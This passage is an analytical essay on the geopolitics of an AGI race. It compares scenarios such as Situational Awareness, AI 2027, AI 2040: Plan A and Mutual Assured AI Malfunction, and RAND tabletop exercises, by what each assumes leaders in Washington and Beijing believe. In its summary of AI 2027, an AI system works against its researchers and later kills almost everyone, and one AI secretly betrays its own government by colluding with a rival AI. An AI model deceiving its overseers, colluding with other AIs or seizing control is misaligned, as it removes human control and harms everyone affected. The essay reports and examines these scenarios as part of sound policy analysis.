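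Protecting data centres from attack could also make inspection harder. The dispersed and hardened sites that RAND describes would give a rival less reason to strike, but inspectors would have more places to visit and governments would have more places to hide a project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Governments that disperse their data centres for resilience may have to assure each other by disclosing the locations.

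Some forms of cooperation don't require inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too. Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing methods for controlling advanced AI for the same reason, and note that even research done by one country alone could make every country's systems safer. Unlike locks on bombs, however, methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so a government that held the winner-take-all view might hesitate to share them with its rival. Warnings about accidents give away much less, which may be why the two governments began with an incident channel in 2026.

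## What published race scenarios assume leaders believe

Scenarios about a race to AGI depend on assumptions about what leaders in Washington and Beijing will think of the technology, as well as how quickly it will improve. The best-known scenarios assume that leaders who now doubt the winner-take-all view, or have never considered it, will adopt it within a few years. In one of them, Beijing changes its mind on a date that has already passed.

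### *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He expected the American national security establishment to recognise AGI's importance as AI improved, and to start a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Chinese leaders to recognise it too, and to try to catch up by building huge data centres and stealing American research.

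Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on Washington deciding to take charge. If American leaders never come to think AGI is decisive, companies build it with ordinary commercial security, and he expects China to steal it. The United States has a safer lead than he feared, and much less reason to hurry, if Chinese leaders never come to see AGI as decisive. He could answer that they might change their minds within months once the results were obvious. That is a good argument for guarding the laboratories early, but a weaker one for an open crash programme, which might itself persuade them.

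*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether a small lead would be decisive. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at step 29. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a large gap, and a rival can keep it small by stealing models.

The US government has done only part of what Aschenbrenner predicted. Five months after his essays, a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress did not create one, though his deadline is still a year or two away. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the essays have reportedly been influential in American policy circles, so officials who sound like Aschenbrenner may have got the language from him. That makes their speeches weak evidence that he correctly predicted what they would conclude for themselves.

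### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for each change in what leaders believe. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month.

In the story, Beijing changes its policy first. In mid-2026 China's leader, who distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, gives in to hawks who say he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalise AI research and sends more than 80% of new chips to one secure site beside a nuclear power plant. A single project soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

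Nothing like this was visible in the real mid-2026. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and Xi compared AI to electricity in July. Xi could have changed his mind in secret, but in the scenario he builds what would be the largest cluster in the world, and satellites would probably have spotted the construction.

American leaders in the story take longer to be convinced. AI has just risen from fifth to second among the administration's priorities when the theft happens in February 2027, and the president still refuses to nationalise OpenBrain. By May the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what follows from it. They are convinced in August, when OpenBrain's AI is doing research 25 times faster than people could alone. Two months' work then equals about four years at the ordinary pace, so even a short lag looks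 dangerous. Both governments now think that small differences in AI will become critical military gaps. The Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and Chinese proposals for arms control make no progress.

The two endings differ in whether leaders believe they can control the AI. In October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the system. China's leader then offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, because he fears that America could overthrow his government and his scientists have convinced him that AI may escape control. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The president agrees, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

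China was already asking for a deal, so a single change of belief in the White House could have prevented this outcome. A president who feared losing control of AI would have accepted the deal. Deciding that AI was like electricity would not have been enough, because a president who thought so would have stopped worrying about China's two-month lag but would also have dismissed the researchers' warning as science fiction and let the company continue.

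The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is less reassuring about leaders than its name suggests. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, but two months later the governments fail to agree on a treaty, partly because neither wants to look weak and neither trusts the inspections. In February 2028 the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" despite a warning that it could lead to nuclear war. Peace comes only when China's AI secretly betrays China in a bargain with the American AI, and by then the leaders' beliefs hardly matter.

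Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that if everyone realises in advance that superintelligence is decisive, and America is three months ahead, China may have to choose between surrender and something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. In the best case, fear of this leads to a deal. The bargaining model in the previous section has the same two outcomes. Alexander leaves readers to judge how likely the deal is.

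### How the forecast has held up

AI 2027 soon lengthened its timelines, adding a year and a half in July 2025 to its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. That November it added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median dates had always been somewhat later.

They had also said that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. China's conversion was predicted for that earlier period, and the prediction appears to have been wrong. The grounding came from trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, which are little help in predicting when a Communist Party leader will change his mind. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario did better on technology. He credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and something like the dispute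 over Anthropic's Fable model. He is judging his own work, but the point about coding agents looks fair.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, published a later variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind. A president who watched three American companies stay that close together would have more reason to doubt that a small lead becomes a large one.

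### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what it wants to happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains why the leaders agree. In the late 2020s, several shocks like the one from Anthropic's Mythos convince Washington that events are out of control. Its analysts still say that stopping alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes joint rules. Beijing accepts because it shares some of these fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

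The governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, so they do not have to trust each other. The group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheat using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI at the same time.

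China wants much the same thing in this scenario as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, so the two stories differ mostly in what American leaders believe. Those beliefs are also the least supported part of the plan, which requires China to behave believably but simply assumes that the American government is wise. A country that is ahead gives up more by accepting a tie than one that is behind, and its leaders would need to fear the technology more than they wanted to win.

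A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's view by 2028. The reader wrote that a politician who does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to make a deal with China. This is too strong for small agreements, since the two governments set up an incident channel in 2026 without obviously sharing that belief, but it is probably right about a ten-year slowdown. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a separate objection, that the plan explains how each side would monitor and could destroy the other's computing, but not how they would make decisions together.

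According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". He does not claim that leaders are ready.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) but hope it will restrain both sides without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state would not try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

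*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a ladder of escalation from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Germany was not building a bomb, so that precedent is evidence both that states will sabotage a project they fear and that they can be wrong about its purpose.

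MAIM depends on beliefs at two levels. The trailing state has to find its rival's AGI intolerable, detect the project and be able to stop it, and the leading state has to know all of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state would gain 10 by finishing its project and lose 15 if a rival sabotaged it. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 40%. If it thinks there is an 80% chance each that the rival would find the project intolerable, that the rival would detect it and that an attack would work, the overall chance is about 51%, and it holds back. If it puts the chance that the rival would find the project intolerable at only 30%, the overall chance falls to 19%, and it goes ahead.

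A leading state that correctly judges its rival to be unconcerned about AGI can build it without being attacked. If the judgment is wrong, the rival will probably attack the project, and deterrence will have failed because one government misread the other. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if the important governments already believe in it.

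Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. This is doubtful as a description of what leaders think in late 2026. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, and neither speaks as though AGI were near. The weaker claim that each could sabotage the other, and might do so if frightened enough, is easier to defend. Even then, a trailing nuclear power might tolerate its rival's AGI if, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, nuclear weapons would still protect it.

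Most critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* that states could not monitor the proposed red lines and might not believe the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. The difficulty of inspecting commercial data centres, discussed in the previous section, supports the critics.

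*Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage would only delay AGI, because it cannot stop better algorithms from spreading. If companies learned to keep out hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is much more dangerous than sabotage. But the paper does not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and it finds it unclear which risk is greater.

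In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This reasonably answers the objection that MAIM is too dangerous to recommend, because frightened governments may threaten each other whatever anyone recommends. But a state has no reason to deter anyone if its leaders are not frightened, and Hendrycks and Khoja write only of projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival.

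### The case that no race had begun

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the race scenarios' shared premise that a race is under way. It defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, and says nobody was doing so in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights. Some of this evidence has since weakened. The US government has restricted the strongest American models, and the Chinese government has proposed export controls on AI technology. But Chinese companies still publish many of their best models.

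The paper also uses payoffs to argue that racing is a bad idea. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The paper then cuts the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of dangers such as war and loss of control. That makes a mutual race worse, but each state still does better by racing. The incentive to race weakens only when the paper also cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

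The paper's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in a narrow sense. With these numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Restraint is the better choice only if it cuts the probability that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The paper cautions against relying heavily on the exact figures, and most of its case depends on this kind of influence. It argues that a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can still use deterrence and agreements. It takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

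### What players in the exercises were told

In a tabletop exercise, real people make the choices that a single writer would otherwise imagine. Those choices can reveal the players' own beliefs, but only about questions the briefing leaves open.

The most useful published example is RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times. Players advised a simulated American president. In their briefing, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

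In the briefing, China had already made a commitment to AGI at least twice as large as the yearly total of the four broader commitments discussed earlier. The players therefore could not decide whether China was racing, and did not have to consider whether Xi would ever make such a commitment. Their choices are evidence of how Americans might respond to a Chinese crash programme, but not evidence of how likely one is.

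The briefing did leave other beliefs open, including whether AGI was decisive and whether people could control it. Players argued about whether the technical claims were true, what would happen if China got AGI first, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured the more aggressive response described in the previous section. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

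The views of players in RAND's AGI game may have shaped their advice, but RAND did not assign those views at random, and someone who already favoured a hard line on China might have found a first-mover advantage more plausible. People who accept an invitation to play such a game also probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do.

RAND has since run many more exercises. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, with about 13 people in a typical session. Two hours is enough to expose a disagreement but not to reproduce months of intelligence reports and lobbying. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) convened a simulated committee of the president's top national security officials four times for another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights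 from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The briefings matter more than the number of games, because games that begin with China racing cannot show whether China would race, however many are run.

The belief is more central to the design of Intelligence Rising, an older game in which players represent governments and companies that are all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Its facilitators drew on 43 games over four years and reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Because every side starts out wanting the technology, the games are better evidence of what happens in a race than of whether real leaders would begin one.

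*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because the exercises informed the story, they do not independently confirm it.

### The assumptions compared

| Scenario | Belief it assumes | Closest real evidence | Result if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Washington and Beijing both conclude that AGI is decisive, with an American project by 2027 or 2028 | Advisers proposed a Manhattan Project, and Congress did not create one | Companies keep control of AGI, and America has less reason to hurry if Beijing is the doubter |
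| *AI 2027* | Beijing is convinced in mid-2026 and Washington by August 2027 | Chan says AGI is not Beijing's goal, and China has not pooled its chips for training | China falls further behind, so America can pause at less risk |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | American leaders fear the technology more than they want to win, and China prefers a tie to losing | The two governments have an incident channel but no limits on development | No long slowdown, though small agreements remain possible |
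| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state finds a rival's AGI intolerable, and each knows that the other does | Neither appears to have publicly threatened sabotage | No deterrence, or an attack that the leading state did not expect |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Neither state is committed to racing, and restraint by one influences the other | China still publishes many models, but both countries have moved towards tighter controls | Restraint may leave a state behind, and the paper does not say what it should do |
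| Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues | Beijing has decided to reach AGI within a year | Chinese spending is smaller and spread over many technologies | An aggressive American response could start the race it was meant to win |
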